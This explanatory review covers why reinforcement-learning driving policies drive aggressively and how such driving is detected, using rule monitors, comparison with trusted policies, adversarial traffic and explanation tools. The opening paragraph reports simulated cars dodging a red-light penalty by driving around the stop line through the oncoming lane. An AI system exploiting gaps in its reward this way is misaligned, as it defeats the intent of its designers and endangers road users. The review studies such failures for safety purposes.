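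A much more recent experiment in city driving had a similar gap in coverage. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because the training and test simulators define a violation differently.

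### Training traffic that is too tame

*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared policies trained in different traffic on a simulated three-lane motorway. "Level-0" drivers follow a hand-written rule that makes them hold their speed or brake, depending on the car ahead, and never change lanes. A level-1 policy was trained only among level-0 drivers, and a level-2 policy only among level-1 drivers. Both used the same reward, algorithm and number of training runs.

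The level-1 policy became the most aggressive of the three, driving fast and changing lanes often. It rarely crashed among the level-0 drivers it had trained with, but it had the highest collision rate in traffic that mixed all three levels. The tests covered 10,000 runs of 200 seconds at each traffic density, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Two kinds of crash contributed heavily to the collision rate. In one, a car in the left lane and a car in the right lane moved into the middle lane at the same time. In the other, the policy pulled out to overtake just as the car ahead pulled out in the same direction. Neither could happen among drivers who never change lanes. When Li and colleagues excluded both kinds, the collision rate fell substantially.

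The collision penalty had a weight of 10,000, against 5 for speed, but a policy learns nothing about a kind of crash that never occurs in training, however large the penalty. The level-2 policy, which trained among pushy drivers, was more cautious than level-1. Another policy, trained in the full mixture, had the lowest collision rate of all those able to change lanes. However, its reward also included energy saving, which may have slowed it down in dense traffic.

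Srinivasan and colleagues trained other cars to attack the policy's car. An attacker earned a reward of 1 if only the policy's car crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the attacker crashed. The original policy earned less reward among these attackers. A policy trained among them earned more and drove for longer before its runs ended, averaged over 100 runs.

### Copying human drivers

To test directly whether a policy copies aggression from human drivers, researchers could train one policy on all the drivers in a set of recordings and another on the same recordings with the tailgaters removed, then compare the two policies' headways on the same road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied the broader question of how human-like driving relates to safety, using city scenes recorded by Waymo, an American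 operator of driverless taxis.

Cornelisse and colleagues compared three training methods. The first was imitation learning, using SMART with additional training in simulation. The second was self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn by reinforcement. The third combined self-play with a little human data. They first trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for actions to which the imitation policy gave a low probability.

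| Training method | Human data | At-fault collisions among replayed human traffic | Collisions among copies of itself | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.755 |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.725 |

The realism score measures how closely simulated movements match the statistics of recorded ones. The imitation policy drove most like the recordings but had more than twice the at-fault collision rate of the combined method. Its crashes look more like mistakes than copied habits, because its at-fault rate fell from 12.5% with 30 minutes of data to 1.6% with 52 days. More recordings of the same kind of driving should reduce mistakes but would not remove a habit common among the drivers.

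The choice of recordings also matters. For the cloned part of the combined method, Cornelisse and colleagues used only the path of the car that carried the recording equipment, because its data are usually the best. The clone was not trained on the drivers around that car, including any tailgaters. The result shows that a little well-chosen human data can make a policy more considerate, but copying ordinary motorists could have a different effect.

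Human habits can also enter a policy through its reward function. Braoui and colleagues reward a headway according to how common it is in 1,341 recorded episodes of one car following another. The fitted curve peaks at about 1.3 seconds and drops steeply towards short headways but slowly towards long ones. In the policy's "fast" mode, a headway of 0.8 seconds earns 1.15 points, about the same as the 1.13 points for a headway of 2 seconds. The real gaps are shorter than these headways suggest, because the formula adds the length of the car ahead to the gap before dividing by speed. A separate safety penalty starts only when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, so it never applies to a car that tailgates at a steady speed.

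### Haste without a reward for speed

In the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, self-play without human data produced aggressive driving, although the reward had no term for speed. A car received 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. The policy drove very fast and through narrow gaps. Its runs averaged 38 steps of a tenth of a second each, compared with 64 steps for the policy that also used human data.

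Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the aggression to discounting, which makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99 per step, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. If a crash would happen halfway through the fast drive, hurrying has the higher expected reward unless it raises the crash risk by more than about 10 percentage points. Human drivers usually want to arrive in reasonable time, not as early as physically possible.

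The fast policy's crashes were also more severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the change in speed at impact, which is related to injury risk. It exceeded 15 mph (about 24 km/h) in 23.3% of the at-fault crashes under pure self-play and in 2.0% of those under the combined method. The exact severity figures need some caution because the published shares imply an average change of at least 2.5 m/s for pure self-play, but the paper gives 2.10 m/s.

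Practice with copies adds a second problem, because cars that all run the same policy can settle on conventions that work well among themselves but that no human shares. *SPACeR* (2025), which also combines self-play with a model of human driving, warns that such policies may fail to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues found a clear example in 63 test scenes, each with one car on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. Human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait.

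### Aggression as an adjustable setting

Some recent policies can drive aggressively on request. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of city driving. At the start of a drive, each car is assigned random reward weights, for example for collisions, red lights and comfort. The policy receives these weights as input, so it learns a range of driving styles. Some cars drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. After training, an operator can change the style by entering different weights, without retraining the policy. Each car can observe the positions of other cars but not their weights, so it has to cope with neighbours whose driving style it doesn't know in advance.

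*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same method and includes a speeding penalty among the terms, so willingness to speed is adjustable too. Policies of this kind can drive aggressively even when training succeeds, if someone chooses the wrong values for these terms.

Sisask and colleagues checked whether such settings work as intended. Their policy earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and a collision at speed v (in m/s) subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), where C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 50 km/h, a car with C = 1 loses nearly ten waypoints' reward in a crash, while a car with C = 0.05 loses about half a waypoint's reward. A crash ends the drive only for cars with C of at least 0.5.

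Cars with a weight C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. If the weights made no difference, the figure would be about 19%. Two cars were more likely to collide when either had a low weight and so drove recklessly, and a high weight on the other car did little to reduce the risk.

Raising the weight for road-edge collisions above 0.25 had no further effect. Even with every weight at its most cautious value, the policy relied too much on others to cooperate. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in recorded scenes, and in 11% of them the car had moved into another vehicle's lane and been hit from the side or behind.

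For highway driving, Qiu and colleagues give each car a target speed between 0 and 40 m/s and a limit on how strongly it can accelerate and brake. From the same starting positions, these settings determine whether a car overtakes or is overtaken. There is no separate setting for the safety margin.

The same system's rule for assigning fault could encourage cut-ins. The system penalises only the car at fault in a collision, and when one car is clearly behind the other, it assigns fault to the rear car. A car that cuts in too closely and is hit from behind therefore receives no collision penalty. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, by contrast, forbids reckless cut-ins regardless of which car hits the other.

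### Simulated drivers who react in fixed ways

A simulator is well suited to finding causes because it can rerun the same traffic with one factor changed. The comparison between level-1 and level-2 policies would be nearly impossible on a real motorway. Simulated crash rates apply less well to real roads, because they depend on how other drivers react, and simulated drivers react in fixed ways.

Cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model brake by formula to make room when a policy's car cuts in. Makantasis and colleagues left SUMO's safety mechanisms on for the surrounding cars but disabled their cooperative lane changes, so those cars would brake to avoid the policy's car but would not move over for it. Real drivers may brake, move over, or close the gap out of annoyance. Cars in replayed recordings, unlike these simulated cars, never react, so they can hit the policy's car from behind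 after a merge that a real driver would have accommodated.

Which of two policies has the lower collision rate can depend on the simulated drivers around them. In experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, when policies drove among replayed human traffic, imitation had a lower at-fault collision rate than pure self-play, but it had a much higher collision rate when each policy drove among copies of itself. Policies trained only against replayed traffic had at-fault rates of 0.2–0.3% in that traffic and 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues consider it an open question how far these results carry over to real roads.

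Very low crash rates also need careful interpretation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. However, every car in the simulated test ran the same policy, with its weights set to put safety first, so the test included no impatient human drivers. When the policy drove among other simulated drivers in 44,097 scenes based on real recordings, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed more than half to the simulated drivers, some of which swerved straight into the policy's car.

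## Automatic detection from driving data and simulated tests

Crash counts alone are a poor test for aggressive driving. A policy can tailgate for a long time without crashing if the cars ahead never brake hard, and another driver can run into a careful policy. Automatic detection methods therefore use other evidence. Some check each moment of a drive against a threshold or a traffic rule, some compare a policy's decisions with those of a trusted policy, and some surround the policy with hostile traffic to provoke failures.

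### Thresholds on logged driving

The simplest detector needs only a log of positions and speeds, from a simulator or a real road. At each time step, a program finds the nearest car ahead in the same lane, computes the time headway and the time to collision, and marks the step if either is below a cut-off. It then joins neighbouring marked steps, so that a long spell of tailgating counts as one event. The result is the number of events per kilometre or the share of driving time marked.

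The program needs both quantities because each misses dangers that the other catches. Even together they raise false alarms, since another driver's cut-in also produces a short headway. One remedy is to flag only danger that lasts. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) wrote a "too close for too long" condition for highway-env, which holds only if a car ahead stays too close throughout a window of ten steps. They paused training every 100,000 steps to check this and other conditions on 100 test drives, so they could follow the policy's behaviour as it learned. The condition ignores a brief cut-in, but it would also miss a policy that drops back for a moment every nine steps.

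### Traffic rules as formulas

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote their condition in signal temporal logic, a notation for describing how measured quantities such as speed and distance change over time. In addition to "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with an optional time window. Software can check a traffic rule written in this form against any recorded drive.

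Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules this way, drawing on the traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Their rule for following distance allows for cut-ins: if another car moves in too close, the policy's car has three seconds to regain the safe distance. In simplified notation:

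$$\text{always}\;\bigl[\;\text{car ahead in lane} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{once}_{[0,\,3\,\text{s}]}(\text{its cut-in began}) \;\Rightarrow\; d > d_{\text{safe}}\;\bigr]$$

Here d is the gap, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and "once" means "at some point in the past three seconds". The formula requires the safe distance whenever there is a car ahead, unless that car began cutting in less than three seconds ago.

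How strict the formula is depends on its safe distance. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 s, braking of 10 m/s² for the policy's car and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead. With these values, a car driving at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs a gap of 24 m, less than half the 56 m in the earlier example. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, 11 m is enough, a headway of just under 0.4 s. Most people would call that tailgating, but a policy could keep that gap for an hour without breaking the rule.

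None of the nine rules in the paper checks how much room the policy leaves the car behind when changing lanes. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) includes such a rule, which requires a safe distance to the following car at every lane change. A monitor for aggressive driving needs rules against both tailgating and cutting in.

Traffic laws leave many numbers unspecified. German law allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court has put this difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues apply the same figure to cars. Drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, but the law does not define "dense", so they use a threshold of at least eight vehicles within 20 m. Changing either number changes which drives count as violations. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the approach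 to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists an attempt to have a language model translate legal text into formal rules.

### Scoring near-misses

The version of temporal logic that Maierhofer and colleagues use only reports whether a drive obeys a rule. Signal temporal logic can also report by how much, through a number called robustness. For a condition such as d > d_safe, the robustness is the difference d − d_safe. The operators then combine these numbers:

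| Operator | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| always A | The lowest score of A in the time window |
| eventually A | The highest score of A in the time window |

A positive result means that the drive obeys the rule and a negative one that it breaks it.

Suppose another car cuts in ahead of each of three policies, and in each case both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the three seconds are up. The safe distance is then 11.1 m. If the smallest gap from then on is 16 m for the first policy, 11.5 m for the second and 7 m for the third, their scores are +4.9, +0.4 and −4.1. A yes-or-no monitor would pass the first two. From the scores, an engineer can see that the second came within half a metre of a violation, and can examine that drive before the policy commits one.

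Because "always" takes the lowest value, the score reflects only the worst moment. A one-second lapse and an hour of tailgating at the same gap score the same, so a monitor should also report duration. Combining several rules is harder because one score may be in metres and another in metres per second. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, found that dividing each score by a fixed constant left many scores close to zero, because the constants must be large enough to cover rare extremes. The usual score for whether two cars share a lane also ignored their relative speed.

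They instead simulate 1,000 ways the car could continue over the next 1.5 seconds, and score a condition by how often it stays true or stays false. They then train a statistical model that estimates this score in about four milliseconds. The sign of the estimate matched whether the condition was true or false with precision and recall of 0.9999, but the model receives that true-or-false answer as an input. These figures do not measure how well the method detects aggressive driving.

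*ScenicRules* (2026) gives each rule a fixed weight based on its importance and adds up the weights of the rules a drive breaks. A drive with a collision (weight 8) and too little clearance on the right (weight 1) has an error value of 9. The weighting keeps a collision from being hidden among minor faults, but the error value doesn't show how badly the drive broke each rule.

### What rule monitors find in human driving

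Researchers have run these monitors on recordings of ordinary drivers, with very different results. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds. They found that 63% always kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed rule, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Esterle and colleagues studied merging areas in Germany and China, using a longer reaction time of one second. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China, and about one lane change in four left no safe distance to the car behind. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) translates two RSS rules into signal temporal logic and reports that human drivers seldom broke them when the formula assumed fast reactions.

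Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of counting violations. A driver who follows too closely for half a second counts fully towards the share of vehicles in violation but barely changes the share of time spent in violation. The assumed reaction times and the roads studied also differ.

None of these results includes a false-alarm rate for aggression, because nobody had labelled the drives independently. If more than a third of motorists break the distance rule, either dangerous following is common or the rule prohibits driving that most people accept. Esterle and colleagues plan to look for false positives and false negatives next. Maierhofer and colleagues did only a limited check, in which their rules on stopping, U-turns and emergency lanes flagged no violations in recordings that contained none.

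### Comparison with a trusted policy

A rule monitor detects only the behaviour its rules cover. Pan and colleagues proposed a task called Polynomaly, in which a detector without rules assesses an unknown policy by comparing it with a trusted one. People have verified that the trusted policy drives acceptably, though not as well as possible. The unknown policies in the traffic tasks come from the team's proxy-reward experiments. One of the researchers labelled each as acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with those of the other policies.

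The detectors work on probabilities. In any situation, a policy of this kind assigns a probability to each possible acceleration. The unknown policy drives five simulated runs, and every ten steps the program computes the probabilities that both policies assign in the situation the unknown policy has reached. It then measures how far apart the two distributions P and Q are, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance:

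$$\text{JS} = \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$$H = \tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

The sums are over the actions a and become integrals when acceleration is continuous. Suppose the trusted policy has a 60% probability of braking, 30% of holding its speed and 10% of accelerating, while the unknown policy's probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 0.20, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The Hellinger distance is 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector computes either the mean or the range of these distances over the runs and reports a problem if the result exceeds a threshold.

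Each percentage below is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Road and fault in the proxy reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, speed counted only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
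| On-ramp, average speed replaces commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one of the four tasks, and nobody would know in advance which one to choose for a new fault. The samples are also tiny. The 88.9% for the bottleneck comes from comparing nine problematic policies with three acceptable ones.

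Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies found. The Jensen–Shannon detector scores 0.900 at the bottleneck, where nine of the twelve policies are problematic. It can only get that score by flagging all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones. Its score of 0.818 for speed counted only near the merge likewise implies false alarms for four of the seven acceptable policies, and its 0.824 for wrong weights at the on-ramp is the score a detector would get by calling all ten policies problematic. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more of the problematic policies. Pan and colleagues also used the labels to pick the best threshold, which an engineer facing an unknown policy could not do.

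A moderately good trusted policy is a weak standard for comparison. Both distances are symmetric, so they do not show which policy is more aggressive. An unknown policy that brakes earlier than the trusted one, or merges more skilfully, therefore looks as suspicious as one that tailgates. If the trusted policy follows too closely, an unknown policy with the same habit looks normal. The comparison also uses situations that the unknown policy has reached. The trusted policy may never have been in them, in which case the people who approved it never saw how it behaves there.

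Averaging is also a problem on motorways, where a policy may cut in dangerously once in several minutes of uneventful driving. This hardly changes the mean distance, and a check every ten steps may miss the manoeuvre altogether. The range is more sensitive to single events, which may be why it did best on the average-speed proxy, but it performed close to chance when speed counted only near the merge. The labels mark low true reward, which could also come from a car that refuses to merge. This benchmark does not test how well these detectors pick out speeding or tailgating. The detectors seem most useful for choosing which policies a person should examine first.

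### Provoking failures with hostile traffic

Ordinary test traffic may never create the situations in which a policy fails. In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) trained the surrounding cars to create such situations. They tested two drivers in the MetaDrive simulator, one that follows the Intelligent Driver Model and one trained by reinforcement learning.

In the method's first stage, three surrounding cars learn together to approach and encircle the tested car in a simplified world without roads, which takes about 15 minutes of training. In the second stage, they use this training to get into position in the full simulator, and fixed manoeuvres modelled on real pre-crash situations take over once a car is close enough. For example, a car diagonally ahead and within 3.5 m moves into the tested car's lane, then randomly slows down, brakes or changes lanes again. A car behind accelerates, changes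 lanes and overtakes. The surrounding cars have to brake if they come within 2 m of another vehicle or leave the road, but they may still crash because stopping takes time.

Liang and Zheng ran 200 tests for each combination of driver and road, repeated them five times and averaged the results. The two road types closest to motorway driving gave these violation rates:

| Road | Lanes | Rule-based driver | Learned policy |
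|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 21.1% | 26.6% |
| Straight | 3 | 15.1% | 24.6% |
| Straight | 4 | 10.1% | 19.3% |
| Merge | 2 | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Merge | 3 | 19.0% | 26.5% |
| Merge | 4 | 11.1% | 23.0% |

The learned policy did worse than the rule-based driver on every road type, including roundabouts and junctions. Extra lanes helped both, but helped the rule-based driver more. On a straight road, the learned policy had about a quarter more violations than the rule-based driver with two lanes and nearly twice as many with four. Liang and Zheng suggest that the learned policy had not faced such difficult situations in training. That would make the problem a lack of skill rather than aggression.

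These rates do not predict how often either driver would crash on a real road. When the surrounding cars chose their manoeuvres at random, the rule-based driver committed a violation in 0.1% of runs on the four-lane straight road, about a hundredth of the rate under the trained attack. Cars trained separately, without learning to cooperate, caused violations in 5.2% of runs. At the four-lane merge, even random manoeuvres led to violations in 5.4% of runs, and training the cars to cooperate made almost no difference.

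Nobody can calculate a miss rate for such a search, because the total number of failures is unknown. A stronger search might find more, so a low violation rate is only weak evidence of safety. Five experienced testers rated the realism of a sample of the violations from 1 to 5, and the median rating was above 4 for every road type. They gave lower ratings to a few cases, including one in which a slow car seemed to block the tested car on purpose.

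### Deciding who was at fault

Liang and Zheng count as violations both crashes of the tested car that arise from the interaction of at least two other vehicles and very abnormal movements, such as reversing or driving off the road. They do not check whether the tested car was at fault. In one of their examples, another car moves into the tested car's lane, follows when the tested car tries to escape to the left, and hits it because two other cars block the way. In another, the tested car stands still long after the road ahead has cleared, which is closer to timidity than aggression. A violation rate that includes both cases cannot be used to measure aggressive driving.

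Some crashes are unavoidable and so are not evidence of the policy's driving style. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s moves in 3.5 m ahead of a car that the policy is driving at 30 m/s. After a reaction time of 0.5 s, the gap is 1 m. If the policy then brakes at 6 m/s², its car would need another 2.1 m of gap to slow to 25 m/s, so it hits the car ahead even if that car never brakes.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is one standard of fault, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that it assigns fault to the vehicle that broke the safety rules. Applying it to a crash log requires finding the last moment at which the distance was safe, determining which car made it unsafe, and checking whether the rear car then braked as the rules require. In the example, the car that cut in is at fault. A rule that always assigns fault to the rear car, like the one in the training system of Qiu and colleagues,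 would assign it to the policy instead.

Another approach is to put a careful reference driver in the same situation and see whether it crashes too. The rule-based driver in the MARL-OT tests is close to such a reference. On the four-lane straight road, it had about half as many violations as the learned policy, which suggests that many of the learned policy's failures were avoidable. The comparison is inexact because the surrounding cars react to the car they are attacking, so the two drivers faced different manoeuvres.

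A tester can also settle fault in advance by allowing the surrounding cars only lawful manoeuvres. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, argue that an automated car can always comply with traffic rules unless other road users break them. If they are right, the tested car is at fault for any violation it commits in lawful traffic. However, real drivers sometimes break the rules, and based on measurements by Esterle and colleagues, such a test would exclude about a quarter of the lane changes people make. It therefore makes sense to test the policy in both lawful and unlawful traffic and report the results separately, using the first test to measure its aggression and the second to measure how well it copes with aggression from other drivers.

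## Detection by people: explanations, comparisons and driving tests

A person watching a policy drive can recognise a rude cut-in that no written rule covers. But nobody can watch thousands of hours of simulated driving, so researchers look for short material that lets viewers work out which goals a policy prioritises when goals conflict. To test the material, they show people examples from policies trained with known rewards and count how often those people name the stronger reward.

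### Clips and explanations of a single policy

The usual baseline is HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks clips of important moments from recorded runs. A moment is important if, by the policy's own estimates, a great deal of future reward depends on the next action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Some versions subtract the second-best action's estimate instead of the worst one's.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested such clips on 127 people, using policies trained in highway-env. One policy, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane, and lost 3 for a crash. Participants judged which of two rewards the policy prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them, so guessing would be right a third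 of the time. For this policy, people who watched eight HIGHLIGHTS clips were right 26% of the time, and people who watched clips of random moments were right 18% of the time.

Bar charts of expected reward helped more. In reward decomposition, the policy learns a separate estimate for each part of the reward and acts on their sum, so a chart can show how much speed, lane changes and lane position each contribute to an action's expected reward. Accuracy for Fast and Furious rose to 55% (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%) when these bars appeared beside still images of the HIGHLIGHTS moments. Across all four policies, the bars improved accuracy, but choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random made no significant difference.

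Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, also showed what would have happened otherwise. Their program, COViz, forces the policy to take its second-choice action, lets it drive on for seven steps, and displays this path together with the real one. In a study of 115 people, each group saw one kind of material about three highway policies:

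| Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% |
| Clips with the alternative path | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| Alternative path and reward bars | 64% |

In another study, 49 people each saw all the explanations except plain clips, and the figures were nearly the same. Accuracy doubled from the top row of the table to the bottom, but participants' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly, so a reviewer who feels sure about a policy may have misread it.

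Neither study tested whether people can recognise danger. The questions were about speed, lane changes and lane position, and the collision penalty did not have its own bar. A viewer could learn that a policy gives speed the most weight without learning how short a gap it accepts. HIGHLIGHTS has a related weakness, because it relies on the policy's own estimates. If a policy has not learned that tailgating is risky, its estimated reward may be about the same for keeping a short gap as for dropping back, and HIGHLIGHTS will then rank that moment low.

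### Clips of two policies that choose differently

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, designed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS for comparing two policies. One policy drives, and at every step the program checks what the other would do. When their actions differ, the program lets the other policy take over for ten steps, records the result, then returns to the point where they split and lets the original driver continue. The policies later swap roles, because whichever one drives determines the situations that arise. The program ranks each disagreement by where the two paths end:

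$$\text{importance} = \bigl|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\bigr|, \qquad V(s) = V_1(s) + V_2(s)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the situations that the two policies reach, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their estimates of future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each of the five most important disagreements, excluding near-duplicates, becomes a clip that shows both cars on the same stretch of road.

In an experiment with the video game Frogger, 74 people tried to pick the better of two players. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips were right significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, for all three pairs of players. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best player was indecisive, and Amitai and Amir suspect that a single clip of the frog hopping between logs gave them that impression.

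The highway experiment gave a weaker result. Its 45 participants judged which of two policies showed more of a given trait. All the policies were rewarded for avoiding collisions. ClearLane was also rewarded for speed and distance to the car ahead, SocialDistance for distance to all the nearest cars, and FastRight for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants compared FastRight with SocialDistance significantly better using DISAGREEMENTS clips than HIGHLIGHTS clips (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of SocialDistance happened to show it only in the right-hand lane.

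DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question about ClearLane and FastRight, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.187). In some clips ClearLane had an empty lane and drove faster than FastRight, so it seemed to give distance less priority. With only five clips, a few unusual moments can make the more careful policy look like the aggressive one.

The ranking formula also suits differences in skill better than differences in driving style. Suppose an aggressive policy ends up tailgating, which it rates 0.9 and a cautious policy rates 0.3, for a sum of 1.2. The cautious policy ends up with a long gap, which the aggressive policy rates 0.5 and the cautious one rates 0.8, for a sum of 1.3. The importance is the difference between the sums, which is only 0.1 because the policies' opposite ratings nearly cancel. A disagreement ranks high when both policies rate one outcome high and the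 other low, as when one car gets stuck.

Rare events may be missing from the recordings that are ranked. Amitai and Amir used ten runs. If each lasted 80 seconds, the recordings would cover about 13 minutes. A dangerous cut-in that happens once an hour on average would be missing from four out of five sets of that length. Septon and colleagues drew their clips from 2,000 runs, which are much more likely to include a rare event, but the event still has to rank among the top eight. A rule monitor could instead choose the clips with the lowest safety scores, and people could then judge whether the driving was aggressive.

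### Preference or lack of skill

A reckless policy and an incompetent one may both merge too closely. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to tell them apart. They collect disagreements as Amitai and Amir do, but count one as a difference of preference only if it meets three conditions:

- Averaged over the two policies, the preference for the chosen action over the alternatives is strong.
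- Both policies expect similar reward from the situation in which they split.
- Ten steps later, each expects similar reward from the situation that its own driving has led to.

If one policy had simply driven badly, its expected reward at the end would usually be lower than the other's, and the method would discard the disagreement.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated merge from the middle lane into the right-hand lane, where another car holds a constant speed. A safety-oriented policy slows down and merges behind that car. They trained other policies with increasing reward for progress and compared each with the safety-oriented one over 1,000 runs.

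| Weight on progress | Where the policy merges | Disagreements | Classed as preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behind | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | In front | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | In front | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | In front | 2,756 | 927 |

They also compared policies trained on identical rewards, and compared trained policies with ones that had a tenth of the training. Each comparison produced between 1,800 and 3,000 disagreements, and the method classed none as preference. Two policies with the same goals and the same amount of training still chose different actions at least about twice per run, so a raw count of disagreements is poor evidence of aggression.

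The program then writes an explanation by comparing where the two policies end up. In the merging task, the explanation was that the safety-oriented policy ends up with smaller values of x, y, h and v and a larger u than the aggressive one. This means the safety-oriented car is slower and further back, with a different sideways position, heading and steering angle. The explanation leaves out the gap to the other car, which largely determines whether merging in front is aggressive or merely assertive. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people understand these explanations.

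Like HIGHLIGHTS, the method relies on each policy's own estimates, so a policy's failure to learn about a danger can look like a preference. The measure of how strongly a policy favours an action also depends on the scale of the rewards. If only two actions are in contention, with estimates of 10 and 9, the better one scores 73%, below the 80% threshold. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the score above 99.9% without changing how the car drives.

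### A driving test with a guarantee

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask in *Value Alignment Verification* whether a few questions could certify that a policy agrees with a person's reward function. They compare these questions to a driver's test, and the same test should work for any policy.

An invented example shows how few questions may be enough. Suppose that only seconds saved and seconds spent too close to another car matter, and that the person accepts one second too close only if it saves at least 10 seconds. If a policy rejects one second too close to save 5 seconds but accepts it to save 20, its threshold is between 5 and 20 seconds. Asking about a saving of 2 seconds would add nothing, since a policy that refuses at 5 must also refuse at 2. To narrow this range, the tester would ask about savings closer to 10 seconds.

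The general method treats a reward function as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance to other cars. When a policy prefers drive A to drive B, its weights w′ must satisfy

$$w' \cdot \bigl(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\bigr) > 0$$

where Φ is the discounted total of each feature over a drive. Every correct answer rules out some weights. Software discards questions whose answers follow from the others, and the remaining ones form the test. Brown and colleagues prove that a suitable set of questions guarantees exact agreement, in the sense that whatever behaviour is best under the policy's reward is also best under the person's.

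The proof assumes that the policy always takes the best action under its own reward, and that this reward uses the same features as the person's. The tester must also have a way to query the policy's reward, its estimates of future reward or its preferences between drives, because observing its actions in selected situations cannot give an exact guarantee. These conditions are hard for a learned driving policy to meet. A cloned policy has no reward function to query, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning maximises its reward only approximately, so it could tailgate even if its reward function passes the test.

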